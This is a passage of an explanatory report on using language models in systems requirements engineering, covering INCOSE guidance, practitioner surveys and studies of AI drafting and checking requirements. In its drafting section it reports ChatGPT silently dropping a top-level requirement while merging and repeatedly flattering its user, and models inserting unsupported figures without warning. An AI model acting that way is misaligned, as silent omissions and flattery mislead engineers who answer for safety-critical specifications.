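# AI-assisted requirements engineering: review, traceability and the engineer's accountability

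## What is AI-assisted requirements engineering, and why does it need governing?

Requirements engineering is the part of systems engineering that defines what a system must do. Engineers collect what users, operators and regulators want, turn it into testable written statements, and keep those statements organized as the design changes. In AI-assisted requirements engineering, software built on a large language model does some of the drafting, rewriting, checking or cross-referencing. The finished system need not contain any AI. For example, a chatbot can help write the specification of a purely mechanical brake.

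AI appeals to engineers in large part because they have so many requirements to handle. A mid-range car involves around 50,000 mechanical requirements and legal rules, and its electronics and software can add up to 450,000 more. *AI applications in requirements engineering* (Dogru, Penkert and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures to explain why engineers want help. The figures come from Siemens, which sells requirements management software. Sorting, comparing and linking that many requirements by hand is slow and error-prone.

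### From a need to a test

The International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) is the field's main professional body. Its *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023) defines a need as an agreed expectation of a system and a requirement as an agreed obligation on it. Engineers derive the requirement from the need by a formal procedure that INCOSE calls a transformation.

For example, drivers need a car parked on a hill to stay where they left it. An engineer derives a requirement from that need: the parking brake shall hold the fully loaded car stationary on a slope of 20 percent (an invented figure). The figure is based on an analysis of how steep streets get and how much the car can weigh, and INCOSE treats that analysis as no less important than the wording. Specialists in braking, safety and testing then review the requirement. If they accept it, a named engineer approves it and adds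 it to the baseline, the approved version of the specification. After that, any change has to go through a formal procedure. In its requirements checklist, NASA asks for a rationale beside each requirement and asks engineers to confirm the assumptions before baselining.

In the design stage that follows, the brake team splits the requirement into smaller ones, such as a clamping force at each rear wheel, and chooses an actuator that can deliver that force. Finally, somebody loads a car, parks it on a ramp and checks whether it moves.

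The ramp test is verification: checking that the system meets its requirements. Validation is checking that the requirements are the right ones, given the needs and the hazards, and here it means asking whether 20 percent is steep enough for the towns where people will drive the car. If the streets there reach 25 percent, the brake can pass its test and the car can still roll away. This is the basic reason why errors in requirements matter so much. Everyone downstream works from the requirement, including the testers, so a wrong number can travel all the way to the customer with a clean set of test reports. (INCOSE uses "verification" more widely, and also applies it to the check that a requirement's wording follows the rules. The narrower sense is the one used below.)

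A safety requirement exists to prevent or limit a specific hazard, such as a car rolling away and crushing someone. Engineers also record trace links, which connect a requirement back to its source and its hazard, and forward to the design element and the test. When the company decides to sell the car in a hillier country, engineers follow these links to find what they need to recheck.

INCOSE expects nine properties of a single requirement:

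| Characteristic | What it means |
|---|---|
| Necessary | Some need, source or higher-level requirement calls for it. |
| Appropriate | Its intent and level of detail suit the level of the system it applies to. |
| Unambiguous | All its intended readers can interpret it in only one way. |
| Complete | It gives the conditions, limits and qualities that are necessary to meet its source. |
| Singular | It states one capability, characteristic, constraint or quality factor. |
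| Feasible | Engineers can achieve it within cost, schedule, technical, legal and safety limits, at acceptable risk. |
| Verifiable | Its wording allows a check that satisfies the approving authority. |
| Correct | It accurately represents the need, source or higher-level requirement behind it. |
| Conforming | It follows the approved pattern and style guide. |

A requirement is "correct" if it accurately reflects its source, so one that accurately reproduces a mistaken need still counts as correct, and only validation can expose the mistake. The properties also differ in what a checker needs to assess them. Whether a statement is singular or follows the house pattern is mostly visible in the sentence itself. Judging whether it is correct or complete also requires the source, and judging feasibility requires somebody who knows the physics and the budget.

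INCOSE supports these properties with 42 writing rules, including one against words like "adequate" and "sufficient" and another against escape clauses like "where possible". It also defines six properties for whole sets of requirements, such as consistency, since two statements that are fine on their own can contradict each other.

### What a language model does with requirements

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. It answers a prompt by generating text a fragment at a time. It can work from documents that the user supplies, but this process does not guarantee that those documents support every statement in the output, and unsupported statements can look exactly like supported ones.

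Engineers use these tools for four tasks. The tools draft candidate requirements from meeting notes, a tender document or a hazard analysis. They rewrite existing requirements to conform to a standard. They check requirements for ambiguities, gaps, duplicates and conflicts. They also propose trace links, for example between a requirement and the test that covers it.

CurieLM, a small language model from the nuclear industry, does several of these at once. Its developers tuned it on nuclear engineering material. It extracts requirements from safety standards and, on request, rewrites them to follow an INCOSE rule that the engineer selects. The engineer then accepts or rejects the result. In the developers' case study, as Dogru and colleagues report it, processing time fell by 88 percent for extraction and 87 percent for rewriting. The model sometimes misinterpreted or over-applied a rule,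 and the developers relied on the engineers to catch these errors. The percentages don't measure how many errors the engineers missed, and error rates for tools like this one vary a good deal with the task.

### How far practice has gone

Dogru and colleagues mapped which parts of requirements engineering have AI support. They screened 490 publications from 2020 to 2025 and kept 15. Of the 13 that apply an AI method, seven use BERT, an older type of language model that is good at classifying and comparing text but does not write it, and six use large language models. The work concentrates on determining requirements, analyzing and improving them, consolidating them, and establishing traceability. Two thirds of the publications deal with a single activity or none.

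Every approach in the review starts from requirements or documents that already exist. None derives a new technical requirement from a conversation with stakeholders, although the reviewers regard this as a core challenge of the field. Automotive work makes up 40 percent of the sample, and medical technology does not appear. The review covers only fifteen publications, and its search terms restricted it to systems engineering, so it may have missed relevant work from software engineering. The reviewers also call it essential that experts approve AI suggestions before baselining. That's a reasonable position, but they did not test whether the experts catch the problems they should.

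Practitioners seem to have gone further than the published research. For their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg, *Defining AI Roles in Requirements Elicitation and Analysis*, Li and Ren (2026) interviewed six practitioners and then surveyed 67. Of those surveyed, 49.3 percent use AI when eliciting or analyzing requirements, and another 38.8 percent do so occasionally. Among these 59 users, 55.9 percent use it to look for ambiguities or missing information, 54.2 percent to summarize meetings or documents, and 52.5 percent to extract requirements from raw data. "Raw data" could mean many things, but one interviewee described recording practically every meeting and having AI pull out the key points, which is close to the step that the Karlsruhe review could not find in the literature.

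Li and Ren also asked who should do each task. "AI-led" meant that the AI takes the lead under human supervision, and "AI-only" that it works alone. The figures are shares of the answers for each task:

| Task | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led | AI-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summing up elicitation sessions | 12.1% | 56.1% | 28.8% | 3.0% |
| Pulling requirements out of raw material | 21.5% | 46.2% | 29.2% | 3.1% |
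| Proposing questions to clear things up | 29.2% | 41.5% | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| Finding conflicts and contradictions | 41.5% | 41.5% | 15.4% | 1.5% |
| Spotting ambiguities and gaps | 48.5% | 42.4% | 6.1% | 3.0% |
| Helping to set priorities or make trade-offs | 67.7% | 27.7% | 3.1% | 1.5% |

Almost nobody wants the AI to work alone. Oddly, looking for ambiguities and gaps is the most common use of AI in the survey, yet nearly half of the answers reserve that task for humans. Perhaps people like having AI as a second check but don't want to depend on it. Or the answers may be misleading, since Li and Ren warn that some respondents may have marked every arrangement they found acceptable instead of the one they preferred.

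Only 13.4 percent of respondents use AI output without changing it. To verify it, 66.7 percent compare it with the original material, 59.1 percent ask another AI tool or model, and 56.1 percent consult domain documents or standards. Only 27.3 percent ask stakeholders or team members. The first three methods compare text with other text. Talking to someone who knows the need is more likely to reveal that the meeting notes are wrong or leave out something the customer forgot to mention.

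Li and Ren's survey does not measure the profession as a whole. They recruited through personal contacts, LinkedIn and Facebook groups. Most of the 67 respondents work in software, and three were requirements engineers. The answers are self-reports, and Li and Ren concede in their thesis that people may overstate how carefully they check. The survey is at best weak evidence about engineers who specify brakes or medical devices.

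Systems engineers are paying attention to AI. Bank, Herber and Bradley (2026), in *AI4SE and SE4AI Exploration*, trace the present research community to a March 2020 issue of INCOSE's magazine *INSIGHT*, which became the magazine's most downloaded issue. The community's annual workshop, held in Washington in September 2025, drew more than 250 registrants and 60 submitted technical presentations. Of the registrants, 39 percent came from academia and 38 percent from industry. A US Army engineering directorate organized the workshop with the Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC), which does university research for the US Department of Defense.

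In its report on the workshop, SERC lists requirements synthesis among the early engineering tasks that generative AI speeds up, and it calls human oversight essential for validating outputs and maintaining accountability. SERC also discloses that Google's Gemini partly generated these key points. They are weak evidence anyway, because they summarize what enthusiastic presenters told each other and include no error rates alongside the claims of time saved. They do show what the field takes for granted. SERC (2026) also quotes its chief technology officer, Tom McDermott, who went further in the introduction to a new special issue of *INSIGHT*: "Never has a technology changed our discipline of systems engineering more quickly."

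### The guidance that INCOSE does not have

INCOSE's *AI in SE Practice*, a call for proposals from April 2026, states that "there is no authoritative INCOSE guidance" on what governance and quality standards should apply to AI-assisted requirements, architecture and verification work, although INCOSE is where an engineer would naturally look for it. It adds that organizations are uncertain how to govern such outputs for quality and auditability. INCOSE believes it has only a short time to set out its own guidance before the subject breaks up into "competing vendor narratives".

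At INCOSE's International Workshop in January and February 2026, companies, universities and working groups listed their unmet needs. INCOSE's *Open Call for Solutions* (2026) turned about 200 of these into thirty calls. The call on AI draws on nine of those needs and is one of five that INCOSE rates "very high" for impact.

Any proposal has to organize its use cases by engineering activity, stay neutral between vendors, and cover whole portfolios as well as single projects. The governance criterion matters most here. It requires the framework to address auditability and human accountability for AI-assisted outputs "beyond quality checking". A quality check examines the requirement as it stands, for instance against the nine properties above. Auditability means an outsider can later reconstruct how the wording came about. Accountability means some person answers for it, and a tool cannot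 take over that person's professional duty. A project team could have excellent quality checks and still be unable to explain where a number came from after an accident two years later.

As of early October 2026, nobody seems to have answered the call. There is no public sign of a commissioned team or finished guidance, and in July the program's web page, INCOSE's *Call for Solutions*, still presented the calls as an invitation to the community. This isn't surprising, because the first application window closed on April 30, volunteers do the work in return for free registration at an INCOSE event, and the target is delivery within two years of commissioning. On that schedule, the guidance could easily arrive in 2028. The nearest thing in the meantime is probably "Twenty Tips for Using Generative AI in Systems Engineering", an article in the special issue of *INSIGHT*, INCOSE's *A Decade of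 AI and Systems Engineering* (2026). According to the magazine, its articles express their authors' opinions and not necessarily INCOSE's position, so the tips do not fill the gap that the call describes.

So engineers are already using the tools, and projects have to work out the governance for themselves. The running example of what that involves is a fictional infusion pump. The pump pushes a drug through a tube into a patient's vein, and sometimes the tube kinks or clogs. The need is for the nurse to learn that the tube is blocked before the patient has gone too long without the drug. The hazard is that a blockage stops the drug, nobody notices, and the patient comes to harm. How long is too long depends on the drug and the patient, and neither the need nor the hazard includes a number.

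## What goes wrong when an AI tool drafts a requirement?

Suppose the infusion pump team gives an AI tool the need, the hazard and a page of notes from a hospital visit. According to the notes, nurses often leave the patient's door closed and have to hear the alarm from the corridor. The tool returns two requirements (invented for this example):

- The pump shall detect a blocked tube with a pressure sensor and sound an alarm within 60 seconds.
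- The pump shall ignore pressure rises that last less than 90 seconds, to avoid nuisance alarms.

At a glance this is decent work. Each sentence has an actor, a "shall" and a number to test against. But the draft has five different kinds of error in it:

| Error | In the pump draft |
|---|---|
| Unsupported number | Nobody supplied 60 seconds or 90 seconds. |
| Lost condition | The nurse has to hear the alarm through a closed door. The draft only asks for an alarm. |
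| Premature design choice | "With a pressure sensor" picks a solution before anyone has compared it with a flow sensor. |
| Contradiction | A pump that ignores the first 90 seconds of a pressure rise can't use that rise to sound an alarm within 60. |
| Missing requirement | Pressure builds up behind a blockage. When the tube clears, a surge of the drug can reach the patient, and neither requirement limits it. |

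A patient reader who has the notes can find most of these errors. A missing requirement is harder to find because nothing in the draft points to it. Inexperienced engineers make all of these mistakes too, but their writing is rarely as polished.

### Unsupported numbers

In *Trust at Your Own Peril*, Topcu, Husain and colleagues (2025) compared AI drafts with expert-written documents. Their benchmark was a US Defense Acquisition University teaching case about Bulldog, a fictional robot vehicle that finds land mines and attacks armored vehicles. They split the documents into 52 short passages. Then they gave three general-purpose models (OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and Anthropic's Claude) a description of the vehicle and its missions, and asked them to write each passage in turn. Two researchers independently compared Claude's best set with the original, and a third combined their findings.

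One request was for a limit on the cost of a single vehicle. The experts set it at $0.6 million, and Claude set it at $383 million.

The description of Bulldog contained no cost data, so nobody could have worked out the experts' figure from it. But the model was asked for a specific threshold, and the most likely text after "Development Threshold:" is a number. Topcu and colleagues were worried that the model supplied a figure without any warning that it had no basis for one, though they had not expected a correct estimate. They suspect that such values come from similar documents in the training data or from another part of the prompt, but they could not look inside the models to check.

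A plausible number with no source is harder to notice than an absurd price. Elsewhere, Claude required the vehicle to operate between −20 and +60 degrees Celsius and cited no standard or analysis for the range. The range looks ordinary, so a reviewer would have to look for its source to discover that it has none. The same is true of the pump's 60 seconds.

An AI tool can also add an entire duty that has no support. For the requirement on protecting troops, the experts wanted a mine-hunting robot to detect mines with a probability above 95 percent. Claude's version required the robot to protect soldiers, civilians and infrastructure from a list of threats that included natural disasters and disease, a duty that no test could verify.

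Sometimes the same behavior looks like a strength. John Fitch, a consultant at the training company Project Performance International, used ChatGPT to derive requirements for a roadside crash barrier made of sand-filled containers, and described the trial in the company's newsjournal, PPI SyEN (2026). ChatGPT produced a 13-parameter profile of passenger cars that was supposed to cover about 90 percent of the vehicles on US highways, and similar profiles for weather and safe deceleration. Fitch was impressed, and the profiles did make the requirements shorter and easier to test. However, he describes no check of the values against fleet data or injury research. The barrier's main performance requirement limits the car's deceleration to a target of at most 10 g and a maximum of 15 g, and he gives no source for either figure. Someone should know where these limits came from, because they determine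 how hard the barrier may stop a car with people in it.

The trial also includes a number that had a proper source. The design called for "near-zero maintenance", and Fitch told ChatGPT to read this as no more than 20 hours over ten years, not counting repairs after a crash. An engineer chose that figure and could defend it, but in the finished text it looks no different from one the model generated.

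### Lost conditions and premature design choices

According to its description, the Bulldog vehicle must hold a laser on its target for 5 to 10 seconds so that an AC-130 gunship can set up the attack. The experts turned this into limits of under 10 seconds for passing on the target data and under 10 seconds for establishing contact with the gunship. Claude's version left out the gunship and the time limits. It required the vehicle to share data with other unmanned platforms over 10 kilometers, a distance nobody had asked for.

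Topcu and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. The model seems to pick up a few anchor phrases in the prompt and fill in around them with whatever usually accompanies those phrases in its training data. If so, the details peculiar to one project are the easiest to lose, because few other documents contain them. Yet those details are the reason for writing a new specification.

Fitch gave ChatGPT ten design decisions, with the chosen solution for each, and told it to derive requirements only from those. In two of the ten, it replaced his definition of the chosen solution with its own before he caught it. He then told it again to use his exact wording, and it did so for the rest of the session.

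Premature design choices are the opposite problem, because they add more than the source allows. Topcu and colleagues asked for parts of a Capability Description Document, which the US military uses to set the bounds of a problem before anyone proposes a solution. For more than half of 35 such requests, the models responded with "shall" requirements that had no proper bounds or support. The experts' own document also uses "shall", so the word itself isn't the problem. One of Claude's drafts required 96 hours of operation without resupply, where the experts had asked only that the vehicle be available more than 80 percent of the time. A design team could meet the experts' target with good spare parts and quick repairs, but the 96-hour requirement pushes it toward large fuel tanks or batteries, whether or not the mission needs them.

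In Fitch's trial, ChatGPT wrote a sound requirement to limit the car's deceleration, but added that this should be achieved through barrier mass, spacing and configuration. It labeled the addition "implicit, not design-binding". Fitch still rejected it, because a requirement on the whole system should leave open how the designers achieve the result. ChatGPT also assigned requirements to a "Barrier Unit Container", a part that does not exist in the design, where the side wall, base, lid and inner platform contain the sand. If such a requirement had reached the baseline, no team would have owned it.

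When an AI tool drafts a requirement that mixes what the system must do with how it does it, the training data is probably part of the cause. Most engineering documents describe systems that somebody has already designed, so they mix the two, and a model that imitates them will do the same.

### Contradictions

Topcu and colleagues also asked for a limit on the total cost of ownership, which covers buying and running the whole fleet. The experts' limit was $3.5 billion, while Claude's was $25 million, about a fifteenth of what it had allowed for one vehicle. A reader might not question either figure after seeing only the page it was on.

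The method explains much of this, because the researchers ran each request separately and the model couldn't see its earlier answers. Engineers who draft each section of a specification in a new chat will create the same conditions. The obvious remedy is to keep everything in one long session, but Fitch's 191-page session had a different problem.

### Missing requirements

Fitch's first pass through the ten decisions produced 221 requirements with a lot of overlap, so he asked ChatGPT to merge them. It took at least five attempts to get a usable set. In the process, ChatGPT dropped the top-level requirement, which defines the barrier's job of slowing down the car, without saying so. When Fitch challenged it, it "found" that requirement and three similar ones, then put the first back under a new name and in a structure that broke his template. During the first pass, ChatGPT had accurately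 maintained a running list of approved requirements, as his prompt instructed.

An engineer will probably notice eventually if a crash barrier's specification never mentions stopping cars, but a lost requirement on a lid fastener is much harder to spot. Fitch puts the final set at 125 requirements, but his breakdown by level adds up to 135, which suggests how hard it is to keep count even for someone who is paying attention.

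ChatGPT deleted requirements that it had already written, but perhaps more often a tool leaves requirements out from the start. A model stops when its answer resembles a finished one, without comparing its list with everything the system needs. *Ensembling LLMs for AI-Augmented Cybersecurity Software Requirements Generation* (Perez-Acuna, Martín and Yelmo, 2026) measured how much models leave out. The models had to turn ten general controls from ISO/IEC 27002, an international catalog of information security measures, into specific requirements for a system that tracks goods in a car factory, working from a description of about 5,300 words.

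The researchers reused 24 runs of four models: Llama 3.1 405B, Qwen-2 72B, Mixtral 8×22B and GPT-4 Turbo. They varied the settings and repeated some runs, because a model picks words partly at random and gives a different list each time. Human analysts did the same task. After duplicates were merged, the pool held 183 candidate requirements. Experts judged 72 valid and 111 hallucinated.

On average, a single setup found fewer than half of the 72. Judging from the published scores, the best one produced about 35 requirements per run, of which about 31 were valid. An analyst who reviewed that list would find about nine in ten requirements valid and might reasonably be satisfied with the tool, but nothing in the list would show that about 41 other valid requirements were missing.

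### What combining several models gained

Perez-Acuna and colleagues then treated the differences between runs as useful information. If many runs produce the same requirement, it is more likely to be valid, so they ranked all 183 candidates by how many runs had produced each one. Their second method gives some models' votes more weight than others. The weight of a vote is

w = log [ h(1 − f) / f(1 − h) ]

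where h is the share of the valid requirements that a typical run of that model finds, and f is the share of the invalid ones that it produces. To take invented figures, a model with h = 0.4 and f = 0.05 gets a weight of about 2.5. Another that finds just as many valid requirements but has f = 0.2 gets about 1.0, so its vote counts for less than half as much. Each candidate's score is the sum of the votes it received.

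The table shows what an analyst would get from reading down the weighted ranking. The counts are approximate and follow from the published scores.

| What the analyst reads | Valid requirements found, out of 72 | Invalid ones read |
|---|---|---|
| One run of the best single setup (35 requirements) | 31 | 4 |
| Top 40 of the combined ranking | 38 | 2 |
| Top 72 | 53 | 19 |
| Top 91 | 63 | 28 |
| All 183 | 72 | 111 |

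For roughly the same reading effort, the analyst finds seven more valid requirements and sees fewer invalid ones. Most of the improvement comes from counting votes. On average precision, which reaches 1 when every valid requirement ranks above every invalid one, the best single setup scored 0.684, vote counting 0.825 and weighted votes 0.864. The gains held up in at least 92 percent of random resamples. Together, the 24 runs found every valid requirement that the human analysts had found, even though the models were well behind the frontier.

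Experts had to judge all the candidates before the weights could be set, and the researchers tested the weights on the same factory system. The 72 valid requirements include only those that at least one run or analyst thought of, so the real number of gaps could be larger.

The bigger problem for safety work is that ranking by agreement pushes unusual ideas to the bottom. Many candidates came from only one of the 24 runs, and these included both valid requirements and hallucinations. With simple vote counting, the researchers' coverage-weighted score was highest when the analyst read all 183 candidates. Security requirements guard against attackers rather than accidents, but a safety hazard such as the surge of drug when a blocked tube clears might also appear in only one run, and a team that stopped reading at number 40 would then miss it.

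### Why fluent wording hides the errors

People normally judge the thinking behind a requirement partly by how well it is written. Vague terms and muddled sentences suggest that the engineer hasn't worked the problem out. This clue is less reliable when a language model writes the draft, because the model learns the form of a requirement from a huge number of examples, while whether a particular requirement is correct depends on facts about one project.

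Topcu and colleagues measured the imitation with MAUVE, a program that scores how closely machine-written text resembles human text on a scale from 0 to 1. With open-ended requests, all three models scored close to zero. After the researchers refined the requests, GPT-4 rose to 0.914, GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.975 and Claude to 0.993. The most important change was a limit on length, such as "no more than four sentences". The $383 million robot comes from the Claude set, and its figure included the fiscal year of the dollars, as an expert's estimate would.

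*Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (Dąbrowski, Mallya and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split between clarity and faithfulness. Five small open models wrote specifications from 90 app reviews, using five styles of prompt, and a researcher rated the results from 1 to 5. Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral scored 4 or 5 for clarity with every prompt, and 3 for fidelity, a measure of how few requirements the model had made up. Phi-3 Mini, the smallest model, scored only 2 or 3 for clarity but usually 4 for fidelity. In this small sample, the models with the clearest specifications were therefore not the most faithful. Prompts with explicit rules, such as an instruction to avoid implementation details, did not raise any model's fidelity score above its score with a plain request. One person did all the scoring, so small differences mean little.

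The field's own writing rules can make this problem worse. "The pump shall sound an alarm within an adequate time" breaks INCOSE's rule against vague words, and any reviewer would ask what "adequate" means. If an AI tool changes the phrase to "within 60 seconds", the sentence meets the rule and no longer prompts that question. The new draft looks better but is arguably more dangerous, because the vague version made it obvious that somebody still had to choose a number.

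Chat tools also add flattery. Fitch counted 11 replies that began by calling his input "Excellent", and by the third decision ChatGPT was adding unrequested checks of its own work, some of them self-congratulatory. He felt that this could make reviewers less vigilant in a long session, which is plausible, though it is only one person's impression.

### What the tools did well

Fitch still thought ChatGPT was useful for this work, provided that nobody trusts its output verbatim. It assigned nearly all requirements to the right part of the barrier, gave a plausible reason for each one, and asked questions that led him to clarify his own design. The session took 2.5 hours, plus 3.5 hours of clarifying and summarizing the results afterwards, which comes to about three minutes per requirement in the final set. The trial can't show how much time the tool saved, because he had worked out the ten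 decisions beforehand and didn't time anyone doing the job without AI. The developers of CurieLM reported a time saving of almost 90 percent, but that was for extracting and rewriting existing requirements.

Topcu and colleagues also found that Claude followed formatting instructions well and summarized the military context about as capably as the experts. The experts had asked only that the vehicle fit in a standard shipping container, while Claude listed the ships, aircraft, trucks and trains that might carry it. The researchers thought this was more detail than the document needed, but useful because each kind of transport shakes its cargo differently.

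Perez-Acuna and colleagues cite other favorable results. In one study, a ChatGPT interview about the requirements of a digital twin (a computer model that mirrors a real system) recovered about 83 percent of the elements on a domain expert's list, but also produced some items the expert marked as misinformation. In another, by Hymel and Johnson, evaluators rated AI-generated requirements at least as complete and as well aligned with the need as those of human experts. Hymel and Johnson still concluded that humans remain essential for domain knowledge and context.

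How well a model performs depends heavily on the task. Dąbrowski and colleagues also had their five small models sort app reviews into feature requests, bug reports and other comments. The best model reached an F1 score of 0.74, where 1 means finding every case and mislabeling none. Identifying which quality a review was about, such as security or usability, was harder, with a best score of 0.55. In a separate study of the Rust programming language project, they tested two much larger models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on proposing trace links and explaining them. The explanations averaged around 4 out of 5 for being grounded in evidence.

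They conclude from all this that sorting and linking are fairly dependable, while writing new requirements is more prone to unsupported content. That seems likely, because a label or link points to text that already exists. However, the large models never drafted anything, and the small models never produced trace links in the main study, so some of the difference could come from the models rather than the tasks.

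### Which models the evidence covers

None of the four studies shows how the newest models draft requirements. Topcu and colleagues acknowledge that newer models had already replaced the ones they tested by the time their paper came out. Perez-Acuna and colleagues reused the models from their own earlier study, and describe them as affordable and below the frontier. GPT-5.5 is the most recent model named in any of the studies, but it was used only for trace links. Fitch does not state which version of ChatGPT he used. He had to upgrade from the free plan halfway through, and he can't tell whether this affected the quality.

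Safety requirements also get little coverage. Fitch's barrier is the only safety device among the four, and his trial had one participant and no comparison group. *Culture Clashes* (2026), a paper for the engineering society SAE International, considers possible uses of language models throughout the engineering of safety-critical systems. It warns that their output may not meet the strict quality requirements for such systems, though the efficiency gains could be substantial.

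Newer models may well lose fewer conditions and contradict themselves less often, since both errors come partly from handling long documents badly. It is less clear that they will stop producing unsupported numbers. The pump's time limit is not in the notes, so even a model that read them perfectly couldn't find it. A better model could stop and ask for it. ChatGPT asked Fitch good questions after each decision, but his prompt had told it to pause there.

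## How reliable are AI tools as checkers of requirements?

A team that doesn't trust an AI tool to write requirements may still want one to check them. A checker can raise a false alarm by reporting a defect that isn't there, or it can miss a real defect. False alarms waste reviewers' time, but reviewers at least look at them, whereas a miss gives them nothing to look at. For example, if a requirement allows a pump to ignore pressure rises lasting less than 90 seconds and the tool doesn't flag it, the report will show no problem with that requirement.

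Two studies from 2026 compared AI checkers with systems engineers, using INCOSE's properties of a good requirement. In one, the best models missed more than half of the defects, but the other reports that a much older model agreed with engineers 85 percent of the time. The first study is more convincing, although newer models have already scored better than the ones it tested.

### How to score a checker

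*Two Truths and A Lie?* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from Anthropic and OpenAI on 13 requirements from a NASA design competition. The requirements describe a small robotic device for the International Space Station that moves a weight from one position to another and back. Three members of the research team, two of them with decades of experience, judged every requirement independently and then met to settle their differences. They used seven of INCOSE's nine properties, leaving out "feasible" and "verifiable" because the project documents contained too little information about the organization's capabilities. They also used the labels "no issues" and "unsure of category", which made nine yes-or-no judgments per requirement and 117 for the full set.

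Each model received the requirements, descriptions of the project and of how the device would operate, and a short definition of each property. The researchers prompted the models to be critical and thorough but gave them no worked examples. The researchers ran the whole check 100 times per model to capture random variation in the answers.

They scored each run with several measures, and three of them matter most here:

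- Miss rate = defects the model did not flag ÷ all defects the experts found
- False-alarm rate = sound judgments the model flagged ÷ all sound judgments
- Precision = flags that match a real defect ÷ all flags

In its median run, Claude Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's newest model, found 33 percent of the defects. It also raised false alarms on 11 percent of the "sound judgments", which are pairings of a requirement and a property where the experts saw no problem. Its precision was 0.48.

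These percentages are easier to understand as counts. The experts marked about 26 percent of the 117 judgments as defects, which is 30, so 87 were sound. A typical run therefore looks roughly like this:

| | Opus 4.7 flags it | Opus 4.7 doesn't flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Experts see a defect (30) | 10 | 20 |
| Experts see no defect (87) | 10 | 77 |

An engineer who works through this result reads 20 flags, about half of them wrong, and sees no flag for two thirds of the defects. Wrong flags are this common despite a false-alarm rate of only 11 percent because there are nearly three times as many sound judgments as defects.

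Vendors often quote accuracy, the share of all judgments that are right. Here it is (10 + 77) ÷ 117, or 74 percent. A program that never flagged anything would have the same accuracy, because it would also get 87 of the 117 right.

### Ten models, and no steady progress

The other models either found very little or raised more false alarms. These are the medians for seven of the ten:

| Model | Released | Defects found | False-alarm rate |
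|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0% | 15% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 47% | 24% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 27% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 27% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 30% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 33% | 11% |

GPT-5 found the most defects, about 14 of the 30, but also raised about 21 false alarms. Three older Claude models each found 13 percent or less. None of the three later OpenAI models in the test found as many defects as GPT-5, so a team that upgrades its checker to the latest version can't assume it will catch more.

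The paper's abstract wrongly states that the best Anthropic model detects a median of 47 percent of the defects with 11 percent false alarms. According to the body of the paper, the 47 percent is the result for OpenAI's GPT-5, and the 11 percent is for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. No model in the test achieved both, so the abstract overstates how well the technology performed.

GPT-4o's row shows a 15 percent false-alarm rate even though the model found no defects. The experts had found at least one defect in every requirement, so the researchers counted each "no issues" verdict as a false alarm. GPT-4o apparently passed all 13 requirements in a typical run, and 13 out of 87 sound judgments is 15 percent. This scoring rule accounts for only about one of Opus 4.7's ten false alarms.

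### Which defects the models missed

The rates that Shefa and colleagues give for each property allow a rough count of what Opus 4.7 found in a typical run:

| Property | Defects | Found | Sound judgments | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conforming | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Correct | 9 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Unambiguous | 4 | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Appropriate | 2 | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| Complete | 2 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| Singular | 2 | 1 | 11 | 2 |
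| Necessary | 1 | 0 | 12 | 2 |

In all 100 runs, Opus 4.7 missed the only necessity defect, and it typically flagged two necessary requirements as unnecessary. The correctness result is more convincing evidence of poor performance because there were nine defects and no run found more than one.

To judge correctness, a checker has to compare the requirement with its source. In the pump draft, "sound an alarm" reads well, and the defect is visible only to a checker who considers that the nurse is in the corridor with the door closed. Opus 4.7 was given the project description but still seems to have judged the requirements mostly by their wording. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use one AI tool to check another, because the errors that AI drafts tend to contain, such as lost conditions and unsupported numbers, mostly show up only when the requirement is compared with its source.

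The conformance result is weaker evidence against the model than it looks, because the prompt contained no pattern or style guide for the requirements to conform to. The model had to guess which rules the experts had in mind, and a third of all the defects depended on those rules.

The study also treats every defect as equally serious. Independent developers had built working devices from the original NASA requirements, so at least some of the defects can't have done much harm. A tool that missed 20 trivial defects would be far more useful than one that missed two dangerous ones, but these scores don't measure that difference.

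### Why running the check again doesn't help much

Across identical runs, Opus 4.7 found between 13 and 50 percent of the defects. An obvious response is to run the check several times and combine everything it flags.

Suppose each run misses any given defect with probability m, independently of the other runs. The chance that all n runs miss it is then mⁿ. With m = 0.67, ten runs would all miss a given defect only about 2 percent of the time, so the pooled list would be nearly complete.

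But this assumes that every defect is equally easy to find. For the necessity defect, m was 1 in this experiment, so mⁿ stays 1 however often the team repeats the check. The average is 0.67 only because it combines defects that the model often finds with defects that it almost never finds.

The correctness defects seem to follow the same pattern. Opus 4.7 found 9 percent of them on average. If it had an independent 9 percent chance of finding each of the nine defects, about 19 of the 100 runs should have found two or more, but none did. The simplest explanation is that the model kept finding the same defect and never found the other eight, although the published rates don't identify individual defects.

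Pooling also collects false alarms. If Opus 4.7's false alarms were spread at random, ten pooled runs would flag about 60 of the 87 sound judgments. A majority vote would remove most of those, but it would also remove every real defect found in fewer than half the runs.

Taking the majority of several answers can improve detection for one model but not another. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested whether two models could detect a particular rule violation in finance tasks with two defects each. Taking the majority of three answers raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's detection rate from 30 to 50 percent. GLM-5's rate went from 32 to 28 percent, which is no real change.

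Pooling 24 runs helped Perez-Acuna and colleagues draft security requirements. But those runs came from four models, which may each miss different things. Repeated runs of a single model mostly miss the same things.

Making the model less random does not help either. Shefa and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 at five settings of "temperature", which controls how randomly the model chooses words. The median share of defects found varied between 32 and 40 percent, with no clear trend. Even at zero, the lowest setting, individual runs found anywhere from 20 to 50 percent of the defects.

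### Why the scores rose on worse requirements

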